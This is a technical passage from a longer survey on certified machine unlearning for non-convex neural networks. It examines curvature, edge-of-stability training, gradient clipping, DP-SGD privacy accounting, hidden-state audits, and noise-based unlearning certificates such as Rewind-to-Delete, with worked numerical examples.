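To test the effect of this negative curvature, Cai and colleagues replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation at a checkpoint and continued training on that. The approximate run diverged at every step size they tried, while the real run remained stable. The curvature of the quadratic stays negative however far the parameters move, whereas the curvature of the real loss changes along the way, as it does between the two runs in the two-weight example. Stable here means that the parameters do not grow without bound, so two stable runs need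 not stay close together.

The choice of data affects these measurements. The lowest eigenvalue is on average lower on a small batch than on the full dataset, so Cai and colleagues developed an estimator that avoids this bias. *HessFormer* (2025) reports that for Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when the researchers used a larger sample of that data. Large negative eigenvalues remained on a dataset the model had not seen. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) has since made such calculations possible for open models with up to 100 billion parameters, but the training data of many open models is not public. The evidence from Cai and colleagues is stronger because they trained the models themselves and corrected for the bias.

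### Training at the edge of stability

The other condition for contraction is a step size η below 2/L. In convex problems, a developer can meet it by choosing a small enough step. In deep networks, the curvature adapts to the step size. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that under full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian typically rises until it is close to 2/η and then stays near that value. In this regime, which they named the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods.

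Litman reproduced it with a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.5, where the greatest eigenvalue settled near 4. Part of the explanation is an identity that holds for any twice-differentiable loss. If sₖ is the length of step k and rₖ is a weighted average of the curvature along it, then

Σₖ sₖ² (2/η − rₖ) = 2 × (total fall in the loss)

The right-hand side is bounded because the loss cannot fall below zero. If the sum of the squared step lengths grows without bound, the average of rₖ, weighted by squared step length, must therefore approach 2/η. In ridge regression with a short enough step, the steps shrink geometrically and their squares have a finite sum, so the curvature need not approach the threshold of 2/η. Litman tested a network with four step sizes, and the weighted average approached 2/η each time. Halving the step size therefore does not bring such a network safely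 below the threshold, because the curvature can double.

The exact level at which the greatest curvature settles depends on the training method. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports systematic deviations from the predicted threshold that differ between optimisers. Andreyev and Beneventano found that in mini-batch training, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient settles near 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains why the greatest curvature of the full loss then stays below 2/η. This gap does little to help a certificate for mini-batch training, because the contraction factor has to hold for the step on each batch, and the greatest eigenvalue of a batch's Hessian is at least as large as the curvature along that batch's gradient.

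Cai and colleagues found the edge of stability in many but not all of their language-model runs. It disappeared when the batches were small or the step size had fallen far enough, as it normally does late in training. A developer might therefore satisfy the step-size condition locally by changing the training schedule, but the steps would still not contract, because negative curvature remained in these cases.

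### How far apart real runs end up

In 2015, Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks, including image classifiers and a small language model, with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. This is close to the comparison in an unlearning certificate. The distance between the two networks' parameters grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. It grew considerably faster when the differing example appeared at the very start of training, most clearly for AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

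Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied this early sensitivity more closely in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both networks with the same batches and random choices. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of parameters. The barrier is their name for the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. On a convex loss, the barrier is always zero. Between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the two-weight network, it is 0.5, the loss at the origin.

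Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a substantial barrier in ResNet-20, a small image classifier. The same changes made much less difference 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, it took changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce any barrier. Earlier experiments by Frankle and colleagues and by Fort and colleagues found a similar pattern with random batch order. Copies of a network ended up separated by a barrier if they received different batches from the beginning, but not if they split later.

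In full-batch training, the deleted record contributes to the gradient from the first step, so a certificate has to cover early training, when runs are most sensitive to small changes.

Experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest that the two networks had learned different functions. If the networks differed only in the order of their hidden units, they would make the same predictions, and a certificate for the predictions could ignore the distance between the parameters. To test this, Kwok and colleagues reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, but the barriers did not shrink. The networks' internal representations of the same images also differed. A better matching method might still find a suitable order.

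Like Hardt and colleagues, Kwok and colleagues did not find that the distance between parameters grew exponentially over training, but smaller experiments have found this for runs that start very close together. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) started pairs of small networks 10⁻⁸ apart and trained them with a large step size of 1. It estimated a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.33, and a positive exponent means that nearby runs separate exponentially at that rate. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) shows in a toy model that gradient descent on a non-convex loss can become chaotic once the step size is large enough.

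These findings are compatible because a Lyapunov exponent describes how runs separate while they are still extremely close. In the two-weight network, the gap also grows exponentially at first and then levels off. Using smaller steps to avoid the instability would slow training. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) identifies a range of step sizes in which runs are highly sensitive to their starting point and training is also close to its fastest.

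Networks already trained on another task are often far more stable. In the image experiments by Kwok and colleagues, longer pre-training made fine-tuning less sensitive to small changes. The pattern was less regular for language models. On two of the tasks they tested with BERT, the checkpoint with the most pre-training produced the largest barriers.

The measured distances are far below the exponential bound, but they cannot replace it in a certificate because they come from particular networks and particular changes to the data.

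### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Several weaker conditions are enough to prove that gradient descent works on non-convex losses. The most common is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least 2m times the difference between the loss and its minimum, for some positive constant m. In *Rewind-to-Delete*, Mu and Klabjan (2024) use it to prove that the loss converges at a geometric rate. They note that networks with far more parameters than records satisfy the inequality near their starting point.

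The earlier example of two identical features showed that the inequality guarantees only that the loss converges. In the two-weight network, two runs can even move apart. The squared length of the gradient is 2(w₁² + w₂²) times the loss, so the inequality holds with m = 2 wherever the product of the weights is at least 1. Suppose one run starts at (1.6, 1.4) and another at (1.4, 1.6), and both take very small steps. The inequality holds throughout, so both losses fall to zero at a geometric rate. The runs end near (1.16, 0.86) and (0.86, 1.16), and the distance between them grows from 0.28 to 0.42.

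With very small steps, the inequality limits the total distance a run travels to at most √(2f₀/m), where f₀ is the gap between its starting loss and the minimum. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore be no farther apart than the sum of their limits, however long they train. If f₀ is 0.5 and m is 1 for both, this sum is 2. But this bound hardly depends on how much the datasets differ, so using it, deleting one record out of a million would require about as much noise as deleting half of them.

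### Convexity near a minimum

A non-convex loss can still be strongly convex around each minimum. Two runs that stay within the same strongly convex region contract towards each other. With λ = 0.1, the two-weight network has minima at (0.949, 0.949) and (−0.949, −0.949), and the Hessian's eigenvalues at both are 0.2 and 1.8. Close to either minimum, a step with small enough step size η multiplies the distance between runs by roughly 1 − 0.2η.

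To use this in a certificate, the developer has to prove that the retraining trajectory reaches the same region as the actual run. This means bounding the gap between the two through the early, unstable part of training, which is the original problem. Kwok and colleagues point out that two networks can lie in a common convex region only if there is no barrier between them. The barriers after early changes therefore rule out a common convex region for those pairs, but finding no barrier after later changes does not prove that the networks share such a region.

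Without a penalty, the region may not exist. In the two-weight network, the loss has negative curvature wherever the product of the weights exceeds 1, and such points lie arbitrarily close to every minimum. At (1.05, 1.05), for example, the lower eigenvalue of the Hessian is about −0.10.

The Newton step runs into the same difficulty, since it divides by the curvature. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the inverse of the Hessian can be arbitrarily large for a non-convex loss. They therefore add a constant λ to every eigenvalue when computing the step, with λ larger than the greatest curvature in absolute value. They also keep the parameters within a distance C of zero. If the Hessian changes by at most M times the distance moved and its lowest eigenvalue at the trained model is λ_min, the result of the step is at most

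2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

from the retrained model. Adding λ makes a single step well defined, but it does not make the loss convex or bring two training runs together. If λ_min is negative, the bound is also larger than 2C. Any two models within a distance C of zero are at most 2C apart, so leaving the model unchanged would have a smaller guaranteed error.

### Very wide networks

Linearisation comes closest to restoring the original argument. It replaces the network with a linear function of its parameters that has the same value and slope at the starting point θ₀. The features of this linear model are the derivatives of the network's prediction with respect to each parameter, taken at θ₀. With the squared loss and a penalty on the distance from θ₀, training becomes ridge regression, so each step contracts the distance between two runs by the same factor as before, 1 − ηλ.

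A real network differs from its linearisation because its slope changes during training. For the squared loss on one record, the Hessian has two parts:

∇²f = (∇p)(∇p)ᵀ + r ∇²p

Here p is the network's prediction and r is its error. The first part never has negative eigenvalues, so all negative curvature comes from the second part, which is zero for a linear model and shrinks as the error falls.

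Width can make this second part of the Hessian small. Take a network with h pairs of weights, of typical size 1, that predicts (a₁b₁ + … + a_h b_h)/√h. The first part of the Hessian has an eigenvalue of about 2, while the lowest eigenvalue of the second is −|r|/√h. At h = 10,000, the negative curvature is at most a hundredth of the error. With η = 0.1 and an initial error of 1, the error falls by about a fifth at each step. If the error at weights between those of the two runs falls in the same way, all the steps together stretch distances by only about 0.5%, even over a very long run, so the two runs behave almost as they would on a convex loss.

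Extending this argument to a deep network would require proving a limit on how much the network's slope changes throughout both the actual training run and the retraining run. Kwok and colleagues found that a wider, shallower network was the most stable of the variants they compared. They tentatively suggest that its training was closer to the linearised case. Making the warm-up phase ten times as long made this network even more stable, but small changes at the start of training still produced barriers.

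## What gradient clipping repairs in a deep network and what it does not

The certificate needs a bound on sensitivity to the deleted record and a bound on c, the largest factor by which a training step can multiply the distance between two parameter vectors. Gradient clipping, which is common in deep learning, gives the first bound for any loss. It does not reduce c to 1, and it can raise c above 1 even when the loss is strongly convex.

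Clipping with threshold C replaces a gradient g by

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Clipping keeps a gradient's direction and limits its length to at most C. If the developer clips each example's gradient before adding them up, the deleted record directly moves an update by at most ηC, whatever the network and its weights. Clipping only the total gradient, which is also common, limits the length of the whole step, but a single example may still account for most of it.

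The bound on sensitivity is useful mainly when training is noisy. In deterministic training, the developer can measure the sensitivities anyway but still lacks the bound on c.

### Clipped runs can still separate

Clipping leaves gradients shorter than the threshold C unchanged. In the two-weight network, the two runs that ended near opposite minima never had a gradient longer than 0.55, so a threshold of 1 has no effect on them. A threshold of 0.1 slows both runs, but they still end at the same two minima.

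Clipping does limit how fast runs can separate. Suppose the loss is an average over n examples. Each run then moves by at most ηC per step, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηC. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, combine this limit with the usual recursion for a smooth loss:

dₖ₊₁ ≤ min(c·dₖ + 2ηC/n, dₖ + 2ηC), where c = 1 + ηL

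For 1,000 steps with η = 0.01, C = 1, L = 2 and 10,000 examples, the first bound alone allows a gap of about 39,800. Both bounds together let the gap grow exponentially for about 465 steps and linearly after that, reaching 11.7. On a convex loss, the gap would be at most 0.002. The linear part also hardly depends on how much data the developer deletes. Deleting 1,000 examples instead of one raises the bound only from 11.7 to 18.6. Some unlearning methods for whole networks clip the gradients on the retain set to exploit this limit.

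### Why linear models are an exception

In a linear model with one output, an example's loss depends on the weights θ only through the prediction xᵀθ. Its gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that prediction, multiplied by x, so it points along x or directly against it. Clipping the gradient at norm C therefore only keeps the slope between −C/‖x‖ and C/‖x‖.

For a convex loss, the slope never falls as the prediction rises, and this remains true after capping it. Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, prove that the clipped gradients are the gradients of another convex loss. For the squared loss, this is the Huber loss from robust statistics. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) gives the formula. With prediction error r and B = C/‖x‖, the loss is

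½r² if |r| ≤ B, and B(|r| − ½B) otherwise

The clipped loss has curvature ‖x‖² along x for small errors and zero for large ones. Clipping therefore does not increase the smoothness constant L, and gradient steps of size up to 2/L still never increase the distance between two parameter vectors. If the developer adds the ridge penalty's gradient after clipping, each step of size η up to 1/L multiplies that distance by at most 1 − ηλ, as before.

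In the three-point example, clipping with C = 1 shortens the deleted point's first gradient from 2 to 1, which halves the sensitivity of the first step from 0.2 to 0.1. But it also clips the gradient of the retained point (2, 3) until θ reaches 1.25. Until then, that point contributes no curvature, so a step on the retain set multiplies distances by 0.8 instead of 0.4.

Clipping also moves the minimum. The squared loss on the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 is smallest at their average, 2, but minimising it with gradients clipped at C = 1 gives 0.25. Song and colleagues construct a logistic regression problem in which no gradient is longer than 1. With a clipping threshold below 1/4, the trained model's loss exceeds the minimum by an amount that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

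### When the gradient's direction changes

The argument fails once an example's gradient can change direction as the weights change. Suppose one example has the loss ½(θ₁² + 10θ₂²), which is strongly convex with m = 1 and L = 10. Its gradient is (θ₁, 10θ₂). The points (0.8, 0.08) and (1, 0.18) are 0.224 apart. An ordinary gradient step with η = 0.1 reduces this distance to 0.18, but the same step with a clipping threshold of 1 increases it to 0.237.

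The two gradients have norms 1.13 and 2.06, and clipping reduces both to 1. The second point has the larger θ₁, so an unclipped step would reduce its θ₁ by more than the first point's. After clipping, most of the second point's step goes into reducing θ₂, so its θ₁ falls by less than the first point's and the gap in θ₁ widens.

These clipped gradients are not the gradient of any Huber-like loss. For the gradient of any smooth function, the first component must change with θ₂ at the same rate as the second changes with θ₁, but at the first point the two rates differ by a factor of ten. The contraction proof starts from the Hessian of a loss, so it does not cover these clipped gradients.

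Song and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in softmax regression with three or more classes and in neural networks with common activation functions. In softmax regression, an example's gradient for each class is its input multiplied by the error for that class. The errors are always equal and opposite when there are two classes, but their proportions can change when there are more. Clipping each class's gradient separately does not help. The certificate for the softmax head on CIFAR-10 avoids the problem because it uses measured gradients and needs no clipping.

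Kong and Ribero (2024) prove in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses* that if every example's loss is convex and L-smooth, a clipped step of size up to 1/(2L) can increase the distance between two parameter vectors by a factor of at most √2. Over 20 steps, this bound compounds to a factor of 1,024. Chien and Li conjecture that a factor of at most 1 can be proved for clipped steps on convex, smooth losses, perhaps under additional assumptions. The two-parameter example shows that some additional assumption is necessary.

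### Private training needs no contraction

Clipping is enough for a certificate if the developer adds noise throughout training and does not rely on contraction. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) works this way. At each step, the algorithm picks a random batch, clips each example's gradient to length at most C, sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. It then uses the noisy sum to update the model.

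The standard analysis compares the possible results of one step from the same current model, with and without the record. The two cases differ only in the record's gradient, and clipping limits its size. Composition then adds up the privacy losses of all steps. The analysis does not use the distance between runs, so the shape of the loss function does not matter.

The privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) states a composition theorem under which 1,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each have a total ε of about 1.6, at an additional δ of 0.00001, whereas adding the values directly would give 10. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) explains that the total also shrinks roughly in proportion to q if each batch contains a random fraction q of the data.

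Even so, the noise can be larger than the summed gradients. With full batches, T steps give μ = √T/σ, so 1,000 steps at μ = 0.268 require σ = 118. In a network with a million parameters, the noise vector at each step then has a norm of about 118,000C, while the sum of the clipped gradients of 50,000 examples has a norm of at most 50,000C.

A model trained this way needs no change when someone asks for their data to be deleted, but the noise lowers its accuracy from the start. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) note in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* that training large networks from scratch with differential privacy typically gives either a weak guarantee or a significant loss of accuracy.

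The guarantee is weaker for deleting a group of records than for deleting one. The clipped gradients of g examples can add up to a length of gC, so μ grows by a factor of g. A model with μ = 0.268 for one record has μ = 2.68 for ten, which raises ε from 1 to about 14 at δ = 0.00001. Keeping ε at 1 would take ten times the noise. The developer also has to choose g before training, because the noise is already in the model when deletion requests arrive.

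### Hiding the intermediate models

Developers usually publish only the last model. When the loss is strongly convex, hiding the earlier models can make the privacy loss much smaller than composition would give. Results for nonconvex losses are mixed.

Annamalai constructed a loss for which hiding the earlier models does not help at all. The model has a single parameter, and the loss makes it store evidence from the whole run about whether a particular record was in the training data. An observer who saw every model could calculate how strongly each change suggests that the record was present, and add up this evidence. The gradient of Annamalai's loss does the same calculation. It rounds the parameter to recover the evidence stored so far, treats the remainder as the latest noisy update, and adds the new evidence to the total, which is stored in digits too large for the noise to disturb.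 Clipping does not stop this, because the change to the parameter is spread over the gradients of many examples.

Annamalai tested the construction by training 5,000 models on ten billion zeros and another 5,000 on the same data plus a single 1. An attack that used only the final model gave estimates of ε that matched the composition bound at theoretical values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. Therefore, no bound that holds for every loss can improve on the composition bound. Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary network losses can leak this much.

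Cebere and colleagues audited models closer to ordinary networks: image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and a 68-parameter network trained on housing data. Auditing a model means attacking it to find a lower bound on its privacy loss. In earlier audits, researchers inserted a mislabelled example and measured the final model's loss on it, but the lower bounds they found were well below the composition bound. Cebere and colleagues instead chose the gradients that the inserted example would contribute, all with the maximum length C and pointing along a single parameter.

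When they inserted such a gradient at every one of 250 steps, the audit of the final model matched the composition bound. This is because, after T steps, the gradients have moved the chosen parameter by ηCT, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of ησC√T. The ratio is √T/σ, as in composition. The √T growth does not depend on negative curvature, since the last-iterate formula for convex losses also gives it when c = 1 and the parameters are unbounded.

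The audits no longer matched the bound when the gradient was inserted only at every fifth or twenty-fifth step. This case is closer to unlearning, where the record contributes during training but not during the steps that follow. Cebere and colleagues then inserted a gradient only at the first step, and chose the loss for the remaining examples, to find out how much influence could survive. That loss has a threshold at C/2, halfway between where the first step would lead with and without the inserted gradient. The other examples push with their maximum strength in opposite directions on the two sides of the threshold, which preserves the effect of the first step.

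They ran this process for 25 steps with batches of up to 16 examples. The noise in later steps hid none of the record's influence when batches were large relative to the noise, and only part of it when batches were small. In the small-batch case, the remaining privacy loss levelled off above zero, whereas on a convex loss it would have kept falling in proportion to 1/√T. Cebere and colleagues conclude that Langevin unlearning cannot completely delete a record from non-convex models such as neural networks. Their evidence comes from a loss built to preserve the record's influence, and they consider it unlikely that one real example could steer all the others in this way. A certificate with a positive ε also does not require complete deletion.

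### The assumptions that reconcile the results

The positive results add assumptions that these constructions violate. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, prove that the privacy loss of DP-SGD levels off without convexity or smoothness if the algorithm projects the parameters back into a bounded region after each step. Chien and Li also use a bounded region and require the gradient to be Hölder continuous, which means that

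‖∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′)‖ ≤ L ‖θ − θ′‖^κ

for some κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 1 this is ordinary smoothness. Smaller values allow the gradient to change very steeply but not to jump.

Chien and Li see no contradiction with Annamalai's result, because their theorem needs a continuous gradient. Annamalai's rounding makes the gradient jump, and so does the threshold in the last audit. Asoodeh and Diaz do not assume smoothness, so the bounded region matters too. Annamalai's construction needs room to store evidence in digits larger than the noise. In a bounded region, noise always gives two runs some chance of landing on the same point, after which steps on the same data can keep them together. This chance may be tiny, such as about one in 1.7 million per step when the runs are 1 apart before the noise and σ is 0.1.

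A privacy loss that levels off may also do so at a useless level. Let D be the diameter of the region and σ the standard deviation of the noise in the parameters at each step. In long runs on a smooth loss, Chien and Li's bound approaches

μ = D√(c² − 1)/σ

The gap is never more than D, the diameter of the region, and stretching reduces the benefit of earlier noise. With D = 1 and c = 1.01, reaching μ = 0.268 requires noise of 0.53 in every coordinate at every step, which is more than half the diameter.

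For 10,000 examples, C = 1 and η = 0.01, this bound becomes better than composition only after about five billion steps, while the corresponding convex bound does so after about two million. In runs of ordinary length, composition therefore remains the best proven bound, and the constructions show that some losses reach it. This is consistent with the limit that Chien and Li prove, which would matter only in far longer runs.

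These conditions are also hard to verify for a real network. The Hölder constants of a two-layer network have been estimated from experiments, but a certificate needs proven constants. ReLU networks can violate the Hölder condition because their gradients jump.

Kong and Ribero do not require the bounded region, and they analyse training that goes through fixed batches in order. They assume smoothness, and their bound grows with the number of passes through the data. With a convex loss, ten passes and 100 batches per pass, their bound on the Rényi divergence is about 5.5 times larger with active clipping than without it, because contraction is lost.

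These assumptions remained as of October 2026. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, describe Chien and Li's result as applying to bounded regions and continuous gradients. Watkins and Arora's own method draws noise only once, before training, but its proof requires strong convexity.

### Differences between examples in deep networks

DP-SGD's standard accounting assumes that every example's gradient has length C at every step. In the depth experiment, private training used C = 42, so the accounting assumed a length almost twelve times the average for the patch with the smallest gradients. Clipping shortened the largest gradients to 42, which removed the differences in gradient length among the most influential patches.

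Gradient lengths vary in deep networks too. Cebere and colleagues tracked the gradient of a mislabelled image and found that its length changed during training and differed between architectures. Early in training, the gradient was much shorter in a small convolutional network than in a ResNet. This helps explain why audits with mislabelled images had found less leakage than the bound allows.

In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Benarroch and colleagues measured how much the difficulty of deletion varies in a network trained end to end. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 500 full-batch steps with gradients clipped at 1, then took 20 noisy steps without one of the images. They repeated this procedure 50 times for each of seven images whose gradients early in training ranged from small to large, always with a noise level of 0.02. They then compared the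 results for each image with networks trained without that image.

A linear classifier predicted which group each network belonged to from its outputs on a fixed set of images. Given one network from each group, it would identify which was which 67% of the time for the easiest image and 95% for the hardest. The fitted μ ranged from 0.75 to 2.31, and the reported ε from 2.05 to 8.69. The ε values use δ = 1/n. Working back from μ and ε gives a δ of about 0.002, or roughly 500 training images. At δ = 0.00001, the same μ values would give an ε of about 3.2 to 12.

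Benarroch and colleagues also cite two earlier studies. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2024 that examples differ greatly in their influence, and that DP-SGD's accounting often overestimates sensitivity. In 2025, Sepahvand and colleagues found that an example's individual privacy loss correlates with how hard the example is to unlearn.

The CIFAR-10 values do not certify anything, because a better attack could detect an image's influence even if this classifier fails to. The linear classifier used only outputs on selected images, and an attack on the weights might detect more. Benarroch and colleagues state that they cannot certify this procedure at any ε, and that contraction generally fails in deep networks even with clipping.

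Measuring each example's gradients more precisely would not close the gap. In deterministic training, the developer already knows them exactly and still lacks a useful bound on c. In noisy training, composition doesn't require c, but it needs a bound on the example's gradients that holds across possible runs. A formula gives this bound for ridge regression, but there is no such formula for a deep network, where an example with small gradients in one run may have large ones in another. The only bound the developer can generally prove is the clipping threshold, which is the same for every example.

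## Certificates for whole networks that do without contraction

Gradient clipping limits how far one step can push two runs apart, but nothing guarantees that later steps of a deep network pull them back together. A certificate for the whole network therefore needs another way to control the gap. Existing methods shrink all the weights towards zero, return to an earlier checkpoint, add artificial curvature to a Newton step, or use noise to mix the two runs.

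### Shrinking the weights

Koloskova and colleagues fine-tune the trained model on the retain set while adding noise. They first scale the model down to norm C₀ if it is longer than that. Each of the K unlearning steps is then

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η(clip(gₖ) + λθₖ) + Zₖ₊₁

Here gₖ is the gradient on a batch of retained records, clipped at norm C₁; λ is the weight decay; and Zₖ₊₁ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The developer can train the original model in any way, with or without noise.

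Weight decay multiplies the distance between two models by c = 1 − ηλ, whatever the loss looks like. The clipped gradients can add at most 2ηC₁ to that distance, which happens when they point in opposite directions. Two models of norm at most C₀ start no more than 2C₀ apart, so after K steps

d_K ≤ 2C₀cᴷ + (2C₁/λ)(1 − cᴷ)

The part from the starting models shrinks geometrically, and the part from the gradients settles at 2C₁/λ, where weight decay removes as much distance per step as the gradients can add.

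The argument with a third process between the two runs carries over, because it only requires a limit on how far apart one step can leave two models. It gives

σ = d_K / (μ√(1 + c² + … + c^(2(K−1))))

Koloskova and colleagues work with the Rényi divergence and state a simpler but looser formula:

σ² = (72ηλ ln(1/δ)/ε²) · (C₀cᴷ + C₁/λ)²

The result holds when ηλ is between ½ and 1, so weight decay has to remove at least half of every weight at each step. The experiments use a sharper version, evaluated numerically.

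Neither formula requires a smooth or convex loss. The formulas also don't depend on the size of the forget set, so deleting one record takes as much noise as deleting half the data. This is an advantage over private training when the forget set is large, but it adds unnecessary noise when the set is small.

Without weight decay, c is 1 and the gap bound grows to 2C₀ + 2ηC₁K. Koloskova and colleagues note that the noise per step can still be small. With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 1 and η = 0.01, the noise per step is smallest at 2,000 steps, where the usual target of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires σ = 6.7. Adding noise once would require σ = 149. But only weight decay keeps the total noise down, and without it the noise of 2,000 steps adds up to a standard deviation of 298, twice that of the single addition. The clipped gradients can move the model by at most 20 in total to correct this.

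### Clipping the model instead

In the second variant, the developer leaves the gradients unclipped and instead clips the whole model to norm C₂ at every step, just before adding noise. Any two models are then at most 2C₂ apart when the noise is added.

The proof keeps ε fixed and bounds δ after each step. Each step multiplies δ by the value from the Gaussian conversion formula at μ = 2C₂/σ. At ε = 1 and σ = 2C₂ this factor is 0.127, so six steps bring δ below 0.00001. A single noisy step would need a σ of about 7.5C₂ for the same guarantee.

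The noise is still much larger than the model. In a network with 20,000 weights, noise of 2C₂ per weight has a norm of about 283C₂. The next clip scales the noisy weights back to a norm of C₂, which shrinks what was left of the original model by a factor of about 283.

### Epochs saved

Koloskova and colleagues tested both variants on handwritten digits with a two-layer network of about 4,000 parameters, and on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network of about 20,000. They deleted a random 10% of the training data at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps, followed by ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. The table gives the number of epochs (passes through the data) needed to reach each accuracy on CIFAR-10. Output perturbation means clipping the model, adding noise once and then fine-tuning.

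| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Gradient clipping saves 8 epochs at 40% accuracy and 7 at both 45% and 50%, so the saving shrinks from 44% to 23% of the work. These accuracies are also low for CIFAR-10, where a linear head on DINOv2 features reaches 98.1%. On the digits, both variants outperformed retraining and output perturbation at every computing budget, with the largest margin at small budgets.

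The researchers also applied the method to a three-layer head on a ResNet-18. The certificates for linear heads do not cover this one because its hidden layers make the loss non-convex. As with a linear head, the frozen layers must have been trained without the forget set.

### One setting, step by step

The paper shows accuracy over time for one CIFAR-10 run, with η = 0.01, λ = 50, σ = 0.25 and C₀ = 20. This weight decay of 50 is 100,000 times the 0.0005 that Mu and Klabjan used for one of their comparison methods. Since ηλ = 0.5, each step halves the weights. It also adds noise with a norm of 0.25 · √20,000, or about 35, to a model whose norm started at 20 or less.

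The caption also gives C₁ = 10 and 30 noisy steps, which do not fit the stated guarantee. The gap bound would settle at 0.4 and the accumulated noise at 0.289 per weight, which makes μ about 1.39 and ε about 6.4. With C₁ = 1, the same calculation first reaches the target of ε = 1 after 11 noisy steps, the number the appendix lists for C₀ = 20, so the caption's C₁ = 10 may be a misprint.

After 11 steps with C₁ = 1, repeated halving has reduced the original weights to a norm of at most 0.01, and the gradient steps together contribute at most 0.02. The accumulated noise has a norm of about 41, so accuracy drops to almost zero. Ordinary fine-tuning then overtakes retraining within about one epoch.

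### Does the original model help?

Koloskova and colleagues conclude from this quick recovery that their method "does not completely erase all prior training" and that the model recovers useful information still stored in it, but their certificate makes that explanation very unlikely.

The derivation of the gap bound assumes only that both starting models have norm at most C₀, so the certificate holds between any two such models, even if one is a vector of zeros. Suppose the method, starting from the trained model, fails to reach 50% accuracy within 23 epochs in 1% of runs. At ε = 1, the same procedure starting from zero fails in at most 2.72% of runs, plus δ. A developer could discard the trained model before the noisy phase and still get the same saving at least 97% of the time. The paper does not report how often individual runs fail, but the reasoning applies to any advantage that appears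 reliably.

The same limit holds for every choice of C₀, C₁ and λ. The sum of what remains of the original model after the steps and what the gradients add has a length of at most half the gap bound. The noise needed to hide the gap has a standard deviation of d_K/μ in every direction. At ε = 1, this is at least 7.5 times the length of that sum.

Output perturbation also adds noise at least 7.5 times as large as the clipped model in every direction, and it beat retraining at all five accuracies. So the saving probably comes from how the runs start. The paper describes the noisy phase as finding a new initialisation for fine-tuning, and by this argument that initialisation is essentially random. Its scale, about 0.29 per weight in the run above, may suit this network better than the standard scale. Running the same noisy steps from an untrained network would settle the question, but the baselines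 do not include that run.

The certificate is still valid, but the method removes nearly everything the model learned from the retained records along with the influence of the deleted ones. To preserve what the model learned from the retain set, the proof would have to use the fact that two runs sharing 90% of their data produce similar results. That requires a bound on the gap between the actual run and the retraining trajectory, which the method replaces with the ball of radius C₀. Benarroch and colleagues likewise identify controlling the sensitivities under non-linear training as the main obstacle to per-record certificates for deep models.

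Mu and Klabjan instead point out that the method satisfies only the weaker definition of unlearning, which compares two runs of the unlearning procedure rather than comparing the result with a retrained model. This objection matters less than it might seem because the reference run can start from an untrained network. It can then be a complete training run on the retain set, though with a noisy opening phase that the original training did not have.

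### Rewinding to a checkpoint

Rewind-to-Delete, by Mu and Klabjan, tries to bound the gap between training runs with and without the deleted data. The developer trains for T steps of plain gradient descent and saves a checkpoint K steps before the end. When a deletion request arrives, the developer loads that checkpoint, takes K steps on the retain set and adds noise once. The developer also adds noise to the original model before publishing it, so the certificate can use a retrained model as its reference.

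In terms of the gap recursion, the deleted records push the actual run only during the first T − K steps. Both runs take the remaining K steps on the same data. If the loss is smooth with constant L and no record's gradient is longer than G, deleting g of n records requires

σ = (2gG/(nL)) · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε

h(K) = [(1 + ηLn/(n − g))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηL)^K

The function h falls to zero at K = T, where the method becomes full retraining. Before that point, both factors grow exponentially in L.

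The smaller of the two test networks shows how large this noise gets. It has 136,386 parameters and predicts from intensive-care records whether a patient will stay in hospital for more than a week. Mu and Klabjan estimate L at 0.2065 and G at 0.5946. With η = 0.01, training took 78 epochs in batches of 2,048 records, or about 3,600 steps. The theorem assumes full batches, but if we apply its formula to these steps with 1% of the data deleted, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, we get the following noise.

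| Share of training repeated | Noise per weight |
|---|---|
| 0% | 505 |
| 10% | 501 |
| 74% | 410 |
| 99% | 34 |
| 100% | 0 |

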